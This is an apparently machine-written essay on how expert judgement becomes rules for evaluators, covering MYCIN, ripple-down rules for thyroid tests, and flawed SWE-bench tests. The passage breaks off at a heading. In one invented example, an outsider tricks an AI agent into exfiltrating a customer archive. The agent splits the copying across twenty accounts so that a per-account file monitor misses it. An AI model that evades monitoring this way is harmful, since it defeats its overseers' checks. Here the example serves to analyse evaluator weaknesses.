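# Tacit assumptions in rule-based AI evaluators built from expert judgement

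## How an expert's judgement becomes a rule, and what the rule leaves out

A rule-based evaluator is a test, rubric, checklist or monitor with stated conditions for its verdict, which a program, a person or a language model can apply. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on such evaluators to decide whether a system's code works, its medical advice is sound, or it is misusing its access, because there are far too many cases for experts to review each one. Instead, experts judge a sample, and somebody writes down how they did it.

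A rubric is a list of criteria, often with points, for grading an answer. An LLM judge is a large language model that grades outputs or actions against written criteria. A monitor watches an AI system's actions or outputs while the system is in use and flags some of them. Any of these can produce a false alarm, which means flagging or failing something acceptable, or a miss, which means passing something unacceptable.

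A tacit assumption is a condition that a rule needs in order to be right but does not state. The rule's author never wrote it down because it had always held where they worked. If the condition stops holding, a rule that has been right for years can start to err, even though its wording is the same.

### From cases to conditions

A rule starts with an expert's judgements of cases, such as a security analyst deciding whether an account's activity is theft or ordinary work, or a physician deciding whether an answer to a patient is safe. These judgements rely heavily on heuristics, rules of thumb that let an expert judge quickly and that are reliable in the situations where the expert learned them. The next step is elicitation, which means getting experts to state how they judge by asking for their reasons, walking through old cases with them, and showing them new ones. A writer then turns the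 reasons into conditions that somebody else can apply.

By the 1970s, people who did this work were called "knowledge engineers". Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, described their job as acquiring experts' knowledge, representing it, and using it to construct and explain lines of reasoning. *Learning Linear Causal Models* describes how they interviewed or tested experts to find compact representations of what the experts understood. They had enough difficulty that the field spoke of a "knowledge bottleneck".

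Each step in turning an expert's judgement into a rule loses something. The expert judges only the cases that turn up. When asked for reasons, the expert names whatever set this case apart from the others, since that is what the asker seems to want. The rule's writer then has to turn "usually" and "it depends" into a yes-or-no test. People's grading criteria also change as they see more of the outputs they grade (researchers call this criteria drift), so a written rule may record a standard the expert no longer holds.

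A careful team will test the draft rule on new cases and compare the results with the expert's verdicts. If the new cases come from the same workplace as the old ones, good agreement shows only that the rule matches the expert's verdicts in that workplace.

### Why a constant condition drops out

A little notation makes the mechanism plain. Let x be the case, as the evaluator receives it. Let c be the context: the facts about place, people, task and system that held while the expert's judgement formed. The expert's verdict depends on both, so write it V(x, c). The rule, R, takes only x. If the writer did a perfect job, then

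R(x) = V(x, c₀)

for every case in c₀, the context where the expert worked. Now somebody uses the rule in another context, c₁, which its author did not have in mind. That is transfer. The rule gives the wrong verdict on exactly those cases where

V(x, c₁) ≠ V(x, c₀).

Suppose the expert's full judgement is "flag if A(x) and K(c)", where A describes the case and K describes the context. K is always true in c₀, so this rule and "flag if A(x)" agree on every case from c₀, however many are collected. The writer reasonably keeps the shorter rule and leaves K out. To find K, someone has to meet or imagine a case where K fails.

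Philosophers of causation have described this pattern. J. L. Mackie held that people look for a cause within a background, the "causal field", and University of Idaho's *INUS Analysis of Causation* describes this field as the region that the cause is supposed to divide. A condition that holds throughout the region cannot divide it, so an investigator asking why one warehouse burned down and its neighbour did not will not accept "oxygen" as the answer, even though the fire needed it.

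The notation treats the expert's verdict, V, as correct, although experts disagree and make mistakes, and some simple rules match or beat the experts whose judgement they were built from. But the argument needs only that the right verdict depends on c, whoever gives it.

### An invented example: counting files

Suppose a security expert has spent years investigating employees who steal documents, and writes this rule: flag any account that opens more than 500 files in an hour. The rule is good because 500 files an hour is one every 7.2 seconds, and nobody reads at that pace for an hour. Someone who opens files without reading them is probably copying them.

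Then the company gives accounts to software agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. A developer asks one of them to find every place where the company's code uses an outdated function. The agent opens 4,000 files to do this and triggers the rule, which is a false alarm. In another department, an outsider tricks an agent into copying the customer archive. That agent runs as twenty copies, each with its own account, and each copy opens 400 files in the hour. Together they open 8,000 files, but the rule misses this because no single account exceeds its limit.

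| Files one account opens in an hour | Expert's verdict on human staff | Rule's verdict | Expert's verdict on the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Flag | Flag | Pass: a code search that a developer asked for |
| 400 | Pass | Pass | Flag: one of twenty copies emptying the archive |

Changing the number does not help much. Raising it to 5,000 lets the code search pass but also lets the twenty copies take far more. At 300, the rule catches the copies but also many agents doing routine work. The count was a sign of copying only because people read slowly and each employee had one account. Neither fact is in the rule, though the expert would probably have thought of both at once if a colleague had asked, "What if the account doesn't belong to a person?" Real monitors for AI agents have the same problem.

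### When only the mix of cases changes

An evaluator can become much less useful even though it treats each kind of case exactly as before. Suppose it flags 90% of bad cases (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of acceptable ones (its specificity), and that 10,000 cases come in.

Where the expert worked, 20% of cases were bad. Out of 10,000 cases there, the evaluator flags 1,800 of the 2,000 bad ones and wrongly flags 400 of the 8,000 acceptable ones, so about 82% of its 2,200 flags are right. Out of 10,000 cases in a place where 1% are bad, the same evaluator flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and 495 of the 9,900 acceptable ones, so only about 15% of its 585 flags are right.

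In general, if p is the share of cases that are bad, the share of flags that are right is

0.90p / (0.90p + 0.05(1 − p)).

When fewer than about 5.3% of cases are bad, most flags are wrong. If only 1% are bad, getting back to 82% correct flags would require raising the specificity from 95% to about 99.8%, which would cut the false alarm rate to about a twenty-fifth.

Passes, by contrast, become more reliable. In the first setting, 200 of the 7,800 passed cases are bad, about 2.6%; in the second, 10 of 9,415 are, about 0.1%. Whether the move does harm therefore depends on what people do with a flag. A reviewer may put up with five wrong flags in every six if a flag only leads to a second look, but probably not if it locks someone's account.

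The mix of cases is part of c. Treating every flagged case as bad is a sound habit when 20% of cases are bad, but a poor one when 1% are. An expert used to the 20% rate has little reason to mention it, because it describes the workplace rather than any single case. Holding sensitivity and specificity fixed in the arithmetic also favours the evaluator, since a new context may well change them too.

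### Five kinds of tacit assumption

The file-counting rule depends on all five kinds of assumption that matter here. Some assumptions are about the setting, meaning the place and its systems, for example that each employee has one account. Others are about the mix of cases, meaning how common each sort of case is. Here the expert assumed that enough of the accounts above 500 files belonged to thieves to justify an afternoon of an analyst's time. The expert also assumed that the one being judged was a person, with human eyes and a human reading speed, and that the analyst applying the rule would know that the weekly backup opens thousands of files and would ignore that flag. Finally, the rule was written to prompt a phone call, so a company that uses it to dismiss people automatically is using it for a different judgement.

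The reader's role is easy to overlook, because a good reader fills the gaps in a rule without telling anybody. John McCarthy (1984) wrote in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections, did reasonably well without common sense, provided that the user had some and understood the program's limits.

### What experts cannot say, and what they merely do not say

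The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi popularised the word "tacit". In *The Tacit Dimension*, he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". To explain this, he distinguished two ways of knowing a thing. He argued in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that a skilled person relies on many particulars while attending to the whole they make up. A cyclist attends to riding, not to the muscles that keep the balance. A physician attends to the disease. Textbook lists of symptoms are useless to a student who has not learned to apply them at the bedside. Instructions always leave a gap that the learner has to bridge by an effort of intelligence.

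Polanyi cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McLeary showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but named the wrong syllables when questioned. An expert's stated reasons may likewise differ from the cues the expert relies on, which should worry anyone who writes rules from interviews. However, a professional explaining a decision is in a very different situation from the subjects of this experiment, and Polanyi allowed that people can often identify the particulars they relied on afterwards, as motion studies do for physical skills.

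The file-counting expert has a different problem, since "my colleagues are human" is easy to state. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins calls this kind of knowledge relational, because it is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to know, which he calls "mismatched saliences". He distinguishes it from somatic knowledge, which belongs to the body, and collective knowledge, which belongs to a society. The standard example of somatic knowledge is balancing on a bicycle, which Collins takes from Polanyi in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. Collins holds that people could in principle state the relational and somatic kinds, but not the collective kind, as far as anyone can foresee. In his example, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a finished loaf may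 fall short and still be acceptable.

Most of what the file-counting rule leaves out is relational knowledge, which a question or two would bring out. Until somebody states it, though, it looks and feels like the other kinds, and a newcomer has to learn it by dealing with the person who has it. A criterion such as "the tone is appropriate" is closer to the baker's loaf. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) disputes Collins's account of such cases, objecting that his evidence shows only social facts, about how people interact, and that he mistakes these for collective ones. A rule-writer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because on either view people learn what counts as appropriate from other people, and a written criterion that uses the word depends on that learning.

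### Why the list of exceptions never ends

It is hard to fix a rule by adding its missing conditions, a difficulty McCarthy named the qualification problem. In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1977) gave the example of a rule about boats: if things enter a boat at one point on the shore and the boat travels to another point, they will be at that other point when they get out. He wrote that the rule is "too rigid to be true" because the boat may leak or have no oars. Once the rule includes those exceptions, a critic will demand more, even one for dung that a passing hawk drops on the exhaust stack. In *Circumscription*, McCarthy added that the oars and rowlocks must be unbroken and must fit each other, and observed that such additions make the rule almost impossible to apply while anyone can still think of another.

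His own answer, called circumscription, was to state the rule with an open exception (a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it) and then conjecture that the only things preventing it are those whose existence follows from the known facts. If we then learn that the boat has a leak, it no longer follows that the boat can cross. Ordinary deduction is different, because adding premises to a valid proof never invalidates its conclusion.

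In this form, the expert's rule would flag an account that opens more than 500 files in an hour, unless something about the account is abnormal. That is an improvement, but somebody still has to supply two facts: that this account belongs to a software agent, and that agents are abnormal in the relevant way. Without them, the rule treats the account as normal and still raises the false alarm. McCarthy acknowledged that the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. People can assume this when solving a puzzle, because by convention a puzzle contains nothing beyond what its wording and common sense supply. An evaluator that runs unattended makes the same assumption about real cases, where it is a guess.

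McCarthy's *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* argues that a critic can say of any axiom that it is true only in a certain context, and with a little ingenuity can usually devise a wider context in which it fails. There is no most general context at which this process stops. The paper proposes giving axioms a context parameter, and McCarthy's *Notes on Formalizing Context* writes the basic relation as ist(c, p), meaning that the proposition p is true in the context c. The c in V(x, c) is also a context parameter.

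Written rules can still work. The qualification problem means that no list of exceptions can cover every imaginable context, but an evaluator only has to work in the contexts where people use it. McCarthy also noted that axioms that hold widely are often longer than is convenient in a particular situation, which is why people say "the book is on the table" without specifying the time or which table they mean. A file-counting rule that stated everything it depends on would be pages long, and no analyst would use it. The company in the example could manage with one extra condition, that a person is working the account, and a separate rule for agents, but somebody would have to notice that agents had started working accounts.

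## Medical expert systems: MYCIN and GARVAN-ES1

Builders of medical expert systems met the problem of tacit assumptions decades before anyone wrote rubrics for language models. An expert system is a program that gives advice by applying a large set of rules taken from experts. MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s, advised on the diagnosis and treatment of infections. GARVAN-ES1, from the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney, began interpreting thyroid tests in 1984. Both programs judged patients rather than AI systems, but their builders got the rules much as builders of AI evaluators do, by asking experts, in this case physicians, how they judged. The gaps in the rules came to light when somebody tried to teach from MYCIN's rules and when the Sydney group had to keep changing those in GARVAN-ES1.

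### How MYCIN's rules work

MYCIN's designers, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, wanted one simple format for all the program's medical knowledge, so that physicians could follow its reasoning and programmers could easily modify it. Each rule has a list of conditions and a conclusion. Rule 543, for instance, applies when the infection is bacterial meningitis, the only evidence is circumstantial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids. It concludes that the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1). The numbers are certainty factors, which express how strongly the conditions support each conclusion. Clancey (1982) notes in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that in causal rules like this one, these probability-like numbers generally mix a judgement of likelihood with one of costs and benefits. A reader cannot tell how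 much of each went into the 0.4.

The program works backwards from the decision it has to make. To choose a treatment, it needs the likely organisms, so it collects every rule with a conclusion about organisms and tests each rule's conditions in the order the author listed them. A condition that is still unknown, such as whether the infection is bacterial, becomes a new goal with its own rules. When the program reaches a condition that only the physician can settle, it prompts the physician for the answer. The physician can type "WHY" in response to a question, and the program prints the rule it is trying to apply.

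Clancey worked on GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students from MYCIN's rules. The "WHY" facility showed which rule the program was using, but never why the rule was right. Clancey was surprised at how little it could help students, because the job had looked routine when the rules came from experts and people could read them.

### The tetracycline rule

One of MYCIN's rules forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled writing an essay in 1975 about why this rule was so hard to understand. He knew what all its words meant but not why it was correct.

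In a young child, the drug binds in growing bone (chelation), which permanently discolours the teeth. People do not want black teeth, so the physician should choose another drug. The rule omits this reasoning and links the patient's age directly to the prohibition.

Physicians had mostly left these steps out unintentionally. When Clancey and his colleagues asked them to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often could not, or they gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly had not been consciously following those reasons. Clancey explains that the steps were left out because they generally stay the same from one problem to the next, so no rule has to test for them. This is how K(c) drops out of a rule, where K here is the chemistry of bone and a common dislike of black teeth.

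The missing reason matters when a physician should break the rule. As Clancey points out, tetracycline will not kill the child, but the infection might. A physician who knows the rule is meant to prevent stained teeth can accept that harm and prescribe the drug, but someone who has only the rule cannot tell whether breaking it would stain the child's teeth or kill the child.

### The age of an alcoholic

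Rule 535 has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, the only evidence is circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. It concludes that the organism may be *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

The rule's author included the age condition to avoid an unnecessary question, though a reader could easily take it for medical evidence that adulthood makes these bacteria likelier. Because the program tests the conditions in order, it drops the rule for a four-year-old before asking about alcoholism. Clancey calls this a screening clause, and he calls the assumption behind it, that a patient who is not an adult is not an alcoholic, a social fact.

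Swapping the two conditions would change which questions the program asks but not its conclusion about any patient. The assumption itself, however, can change a conclusion. If a patient is 16 and drinks heavily, the rule does not apply, and the program loses a piece of evidence about the cause. The medical argument for the rule still holds for this patient, since alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the body's defences.

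Clancey wanted such links stated as separate rules, and thought this one should carry a certainty factor because it is only usually true. In 1993 he was less sure what that would achieve. MYCIN does not understand alcoholism either way, so he asked in what sense a separate rule about age makes the meaning more explicit. The separate rule may make no difference to the program, but it gives the people who maintain the program a stated assumption they can find and dispute.

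### Support, structure and strategy

Clancey sorted the knowledge that the rules leave out into three kinds. Support is the reason a rule is right. The steroids rule is right because steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. Structure is how the terms in the rules relate to one another. Taking steroids is one of several things that make a patient a "compromised host", and the three bacteria in the conclusion are all gram-negative rods, but rule 543 includes neither fact. MYCIN's knowledge base doesn't even include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Strategy is the plan for what to consider first, such as common causes before unusual ones.

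Some rules rest on definitions, some on the identifying properties of an organism, and many on causal arguments about disease. Others rest on what Clancey calls world facts, and these rules seem the most likely to fail elsewhere. In one of his examples, a young man might be a military recruit and so live in crowded quarters where disease spreads. The strength of this evidence depends on how many young men near the hospital are in the army.

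The causal rules also rely on knowledge they don't state. The alcoholic rule, for example, gives evidence for only part of the path to infection. To understand it, a reader must already know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that it travels in the blood from the lungs to the membranes around the brain. Physicians know both facts, so the rule could omit them.

### What NEOMYCIN made explicit

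Clancey reorganised the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN. This took many hours of working out, with the original authors, what each condition was for. MYCIN's diagnosis went from the general to the particular (is there an infection, is it meningitis, is it bacterial?) only because the authors had put those conditions first in about 40 rules. NEOMYCIN has an explicit hierarchy of diseases and a separate set of general rules, called meta-rules, that control how the program moves through it.

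One meta-rule is that the program should pursue any unusual causes of a disease. For bacterial meningitis, it looks up "unusual causes" in the hierarchy and finds the gram-negative rods, among others. A low white-cell count would be evidence for these, but the program first asks the broader question of whether the patient is a compromised host, as a physician would.

NEOMYCIN made the structure and much of the strategy explicit, though some strategy remained implicit in the order of the meta-rules. Clancey compared several expert systems, including NEOMYCIN, and found that none represented support, the knowledge that justified its rules, so a rule like the one about tetracycline would still have come without its reason.

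People need to know the support for a rule when the context changes. Clancey describes a form of meningitis, caused by the organism Coccidioides, that appeared unexpectedly in the San Francisco Bay Area. People usually caught it in the San Joaquin Valley, but these patients caught it without going there. Newspapers reported that freak winds had carried the organisms to them. An expert could make sense of this because the disease worked as it always had and only its route to the patient was new. A rule that required a visit to the Valley would have missed all of these cases, even though it had been right for years.

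Writing the context into the rules also means that they need more facts, and it may make them less robust, which is a practical form of the qualification problem. For example, physicians often ask a general question before a specific one, and NEOMYCIN had a meta-rule for this habit. Clancey considered replacing the meta-rule with the conditions that make the habit worthwhile, such as the physician being in a hurry and the finding being rare. The program would then need data on how rare every finding is and whether the physician is in a hurry. It would also stop asking general questions first in situations that the conditions failed to cover, even though the habit might have helped there.

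### How well MYCIN did anyway

Despite these gaps, MYCIN gave good advice. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested its choice of drugs for meningitis before the laboratory had identified the organism. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its rules for meningitis chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital affiliated with Stanford, including at least one viral, one bacterial, one fungal and one tuberculous case. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment based on the same written case summaries. With the treatment the hospital had actually given, this made ten prescriptions for each patient.

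Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format. They did not know who had written each prescription, or that a computer program was among the prescribers. An earlier study of MYCIN lacked this blinding, and its results were hard to interpret.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases where most evaluators accepted the treatment (out of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
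|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, on average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Hospital's actual treatment | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but its lead over the best faculty member was two ratings out of 80. The differences among the ten prescribers were statistically significant taken together, but that comparison includes the student, so it is safer to conclude that MYCIN roughly matched the specialists than that it beat them. The program's failures are also hard to separate from disagreement among experts. In one of the three cases where MYCIN did not win a majority, it prescribed penicillin alone, as four of the eight evaluators had done.

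Like MYCIN, the hospital's own physicians never missed a treatable organism, but they did so by prescribing more drugs than MYCIN. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

The design held much of the context fixed. The patients came from a hospital linked to the university where the team wrote the rules, and a person had already condensed each case into a summary that MYCIN could use. The evaluators worked elsewhere, so the good ratings cannot have reflected Stanford habits alone. But the patients were the kind the team knew, and ten patients were unlikely to include many unusual cases, such as 16-year-old alcoholics.

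### Maintaining GARVAN-ES1

GARVAN-ES1 had to handle whatever the laboratory received, and it produced about 6,000 interpretations of thyroid tests a year. Its builders developed it while it was in use. Gaines and Compton report in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that the later version had some 650 rules for 60 diagnoses and was difficult to maintain.

Compton and Jansen traced the trouble to the way experts explain themselves. In their view, experts justify why a decision is correct but never report how they reached it, and the justification varies markedly with the context. A pathologist defending one interpretation against another will name the result that distinguishes the two, and will name a different result if the alternative is different. Each justification is accurate and adequate in the context where the expert gives it, but difficulties begin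 when someone takes it out of that context and records it as a general rule.

Maintaining one system is limited evidence that experts never report how they think, though the claim does fit the physicians who struggled to explain MYCIN's rules. Even if experts can sometimes do so, a reason that only distinguishes two diagnoses will be too short to work as a rule on its own.

Rules that must work without other rules therefore grow longer. Gaines and Compton print three cases from the thyroid data that illustrate this. T3 is a thyroid hormone, the free thyroxine index (FTI) estimates the level of another, and TSH is the pituitary hormone that stimulates the thyroid. The diagnoses are code numbers.

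| Case | T3 | FTI | TSH | Patient sick? | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low | Low | Normal | Yes | 32 |
| 25 | Low | Low | High | No | 11 |
| 41 | Low | Low | High | Yes | 15 |

Suppose the expert's first rule is that low T3 and low FTI mean diagnosis 32, and this rule gives the wrong answer for case 25. In an ordinary rule set, the expert has to add "TSH is not high" to the first rule and write a second rule with three conditions. After case 41, the expert has to add "the patient is not sick" to the second rule and write a third rule with four conditions. Every correction makes an old rule longer, and soon nobody can tell which patient led to which condition. With hundreds of rules, small changes can also have large effects elsewhere, because the rules interact. The maintainers of GARVAN-ES1 managed about two rules a day.

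### Ripple-down rules, step by step

Compton and Jansen proposed leaving the old rule alone and storing each correction underneath it, as an exception. They called the result ripple-down rules. For the three cases above, the relevant part of the tree is:

- Rule 0.00: no conditions. Diagnosis 00, no thyroid disorder.
  - Rule 2.32: T3 is low and FTI is low. Diagnosis 32.
    - Rule 25.11: TSH is high. Diagnosis 11.
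      - Rule 41.15: the patient is sick. Diagnosis 15.

In a rule's number, the part before the point identifies the case that prompted the rule, and the part after it identifies the diagnosis. Before rule 2.32, the program tries a rule that requires a high T3, and all three cases fail it. A rule can have an exception, which the program tries if the rule's conditions hold, and an alternative, which it tries if they do not.

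Suppose that the last rule does not exist yet and case 41 comes in.

1. Rule 0.00 always applies, so the provisional answer is 00.
2. T3 and FTI are both low, so rule 2.32 changes the answer to 32.
3. TSH is high, so rule 25.11 changes it to 11. There are no further exceptions, and the program reports 11.
4. The expert sees the report and objects that the diagnosis should be 15.
5. The program finds the rule that gave the wrong answer, 25.11, and shows the expert case 25 beside case 41. Users of the method call such a stored case a "cornerstone" case.
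6. Gaines and Compton list three relevant differences: case 41 is sick, is not marked as ovulatory, and has a borderline-high TSH flag. The expert chooses the first.
7. The program stores "the patient is sick" under rule 25.11, together with case 41.

Case 25 keeps its diagnosis because that patient is not sick. The new rule can affect only cases that would otherwise have ended at rule 25.11, so the expert has nothing else to check. If many earlier cases had ended there, the expert could choose a combination of differences that excludes them all, or let the new rule apply to some of them and write a further exception for those.

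The expert is still generalising from very little. By choosing sickness alone, the expert has decided that every sick patient who reaches rule 25.11 will get diagnosis 15, whatever the other two attributes are. If that proves too broad, the next wrong report leads to an exception under rule 41.15.

### What a cornerstone case cannot hold

The rule "if the patient is sick, diagnosis 15" would be absurd on its own, but it works in the tree because the rules above it supply the other three conditions. The cornerstone case also preserves the comparison the expert was making, so a later maintainer can see that sickness mattered because it distinguished patient 41 from patient 25.

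The tree still doesn't include the medical reason why sickness should change the meaning of a high TSH, so a physician who wanted to override rule 41.15 would have as little basis for doing so as a reader of the tetracycline rule.

A cornerstone case also omits anything outside the patient's record. In the earlier notation, it stores x and leaves out c. Suppose every case comes from one laboratory, which measures TSH with one test kit. Comparing patients will never draw attention to the kit. If the laboratory then switches to another supplier's kit, a new patient may match an old one on every recorded value but need a different diagnosis.

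When identical cases have different diagnoses, Gaines and Compton write, the expert can gather more data, accept the uncertainty and give alternative diagnoses, or add a new attribute to the record that tells the cases apart. Adding "test kit" as an attribute would turn a tacit assumption into a written condition. They note that a program that learns its rules from a database with fixed attributes cannot add new ones.

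Somebody has to notice the wrong report first, and questioning experts in advance is a poor substitute. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* explains that a practical system covers far too many possible patterns of data to ask an expert about them all. Most may never occur, and experts' answers become rather speculative when the data lie outside their experience.

### Ripple-down rules in use

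Compton rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 in this form, replacing its 650 rules with about 550 simpler ones. According to Gaines and Compton, the rate of work rose from two rules a day to ten an hour. At those rates, the old set would take 325 days and the new one 55 hours. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the builders could use what they had learned from the first version.

PEIRS, a later system at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, is better evidence because it grew from about 200 rules to about 2,000 while in daily use. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that a trainee pathologist built it, and that it wrote comments for about 100 of the laboratory's 500 reports a day. A pathologist checked the comments, so wrong ones were likely to lead to new exceptions in the rules. PEIRS ran for about four years, until the hospital installed a new information system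 that could not send cases to it.

Members of the group behind PEIRS and some associates then founded Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company whose customers use more than 800 sets of rules, the largest with about 16,000. Pathologists write the rules themselves after a few days' training, and the median time to add one is a minute or two. One set reached 3,000 rules over eight years. Adding rules to it took about 28 hours in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. These figures come largely from the company, in which Compton holds a small stake, and they are better evidence that the rules are easy to maintain than that the reports are correct. The company also claims that its customers issue more than 80% of patient-specific reports without human validation. This saves a great deal of work, but the method depends on people finding errors, and no pathologist checks those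 reports before they go out.

*Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes a comparison in which IBM researchers used ripple-down rules, a commercial tool and two statistical learning methods to clean up Indian street addresses. All four did about equally well on new addresses from the area that had supplied the training data. On addresses from the whole of India, the ripple-down rules did much better, presumably because the people who wrote them understood what an address should look like. The account gives no figures and its explanation is a guess, but if the guess is right, the experts' rules transferred better because their authors knew more than the local examples could show.

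## SWE-bench: software maintainers' tests used to grade AI

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, grades AI-written code changes with tests written by software maintainers, who look after a program and decide which changes go into it. Maintainers often write a test with a single change in mind, one they have already seen, but SWE-bench uses these tests to grade changes they never saw. The pathologists who wrote ripple-down rules, by contrast, knew that their rules would be used on later patients.

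### From one fix to a rule for every fix

The tests come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. A user reports a problem there (an issue), and somebody proposes a code change to solve it (a pull request), usually with tests. The maintainers comment, ask for revisions and eventually merge the change into the program. The makers of SWE-bench collected such episodes from 12 open-source Python projects. They grade an AI system on each one as follows:

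1. Restore the project's code to its state before the fix.
2. Give the system this code and the text of the issue, but not the pull request or its tests.
3. Take the system's own code change, called a patch, and apply it.
4. Run the "fail-to-pass" tests, which failed before the original fix and passed after it.
5. Run the "pass-to-pass" tests, which passed both before and after the fix and so catch damage to other functions.
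6. Count the problem as solved only if every test passes.

SWE-bench chose its tests by running them on the original fix, so that fix always passes. In the earlier notation, the rule R agrees with the maintainers' verdict V in c₀, the pull request, where everyone involved knew the fix. SWE-bench then applies R in c₁, where the solver has only the issue and the old code.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function accepted a setting called "copy" but ignored it, and asked whether they were missing something. The maintainers decided to retire the setting. Their test requires a warning with the exact wording they settled on in the pull request, including the version in which "copy" will disappear. An AI system that reads the issue and makes the setting work has responded reasonably but fails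 the test.

### Why a coding score matters for safety

In 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several evaluations of whether its models could complete software engineering tasks without help. This ability was a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it tracks dangerous capabilities. Tests that reject correct patches make a model look less capable than it is, so OpenAI could release it with too few safeguards.

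To correct the underestimate, OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question or reported another major problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team selected 500 of the remaining tasks and released them as SWE-bench Verified. The best score of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one.

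### The audit of February 2026

Eighteen months later, the top score had almost stopped rising, going from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the slowdown was due to the models or the tasks. The company took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw the engineers reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

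| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which enforce details of the implementation that the task leaves open | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check functions that the task does not describe | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

Pylint-4551 has a narrow test. Pylint is a tool that checks Python code, and it includes a program that draws diagrams of the code's structure. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes in which a programmer records that a value is, say, a piece of text. The fix added a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, and the test file begins by importing that function. If an AI system solves the problem with a function called `read_type_hint` instead, Python stops with an import error before running any of the tests in the file, and the system fails even if its diagrams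 are perfect.

The tests for sympy-18199 check more than the task description asks for. The function `nthroot_mod` in SymPy, a mathematics library, finds the numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it missed the solution x = 0, which exists whenever p divides a. For example, with n = 5, a = 289 and p = 17, both 0⁵ and 289 leave a remainder of 0. The pull request that fixed this also resolved two other issues and extended the function to values of p that are not prime. The description in SWE-bench Verified covers only the missing zero, but the tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

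The maintainers made no mistake in either case. Anyone working on the pylint change could see the function's name, and the SymPy pull request listed all three issues at the top.

### How many of the 500 tasks have flaws

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and OpenAI gives no rate for the other 362. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests accept at least one kind of solution, but they could still reject valid solutions that o3 did not write.

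Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that between 5% and 10% of tasks were problematic, partly because maintainers had merged the fixes. Merging is good evidence that a fix is sound, but little evidence that the tests can fairly grade other people's fixes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two LLM judges to check, for all 500 tasks, whether every reasonable correct fix would pass the tests. They counted a task as flawed only if both judges answered no, which happened for 117 tasks (23%). On tasks where earlier evidence had settled the answer, this method correctly flagged 89% of the flawed ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. These were clear cases, and the method may do worse on borderline ones.

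Only four flags in that check were wrong, and even those were partly justified. Each test did impose a choice that the task left open, such as the order of a list, but few of the leading AI systems failed because nearly all of them made the same choice as the maintainers.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a language model loosen the requirements the judges had objected to, and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Some of these patches are probably wrong, because loosening any test lets more patches through. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the previously failed patches passed. Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat the gain from loosening the flagged tests, 33 to 60 tasks for each of the 30 best systems, as an upper bound.

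### Why three reviewers missed the flaws

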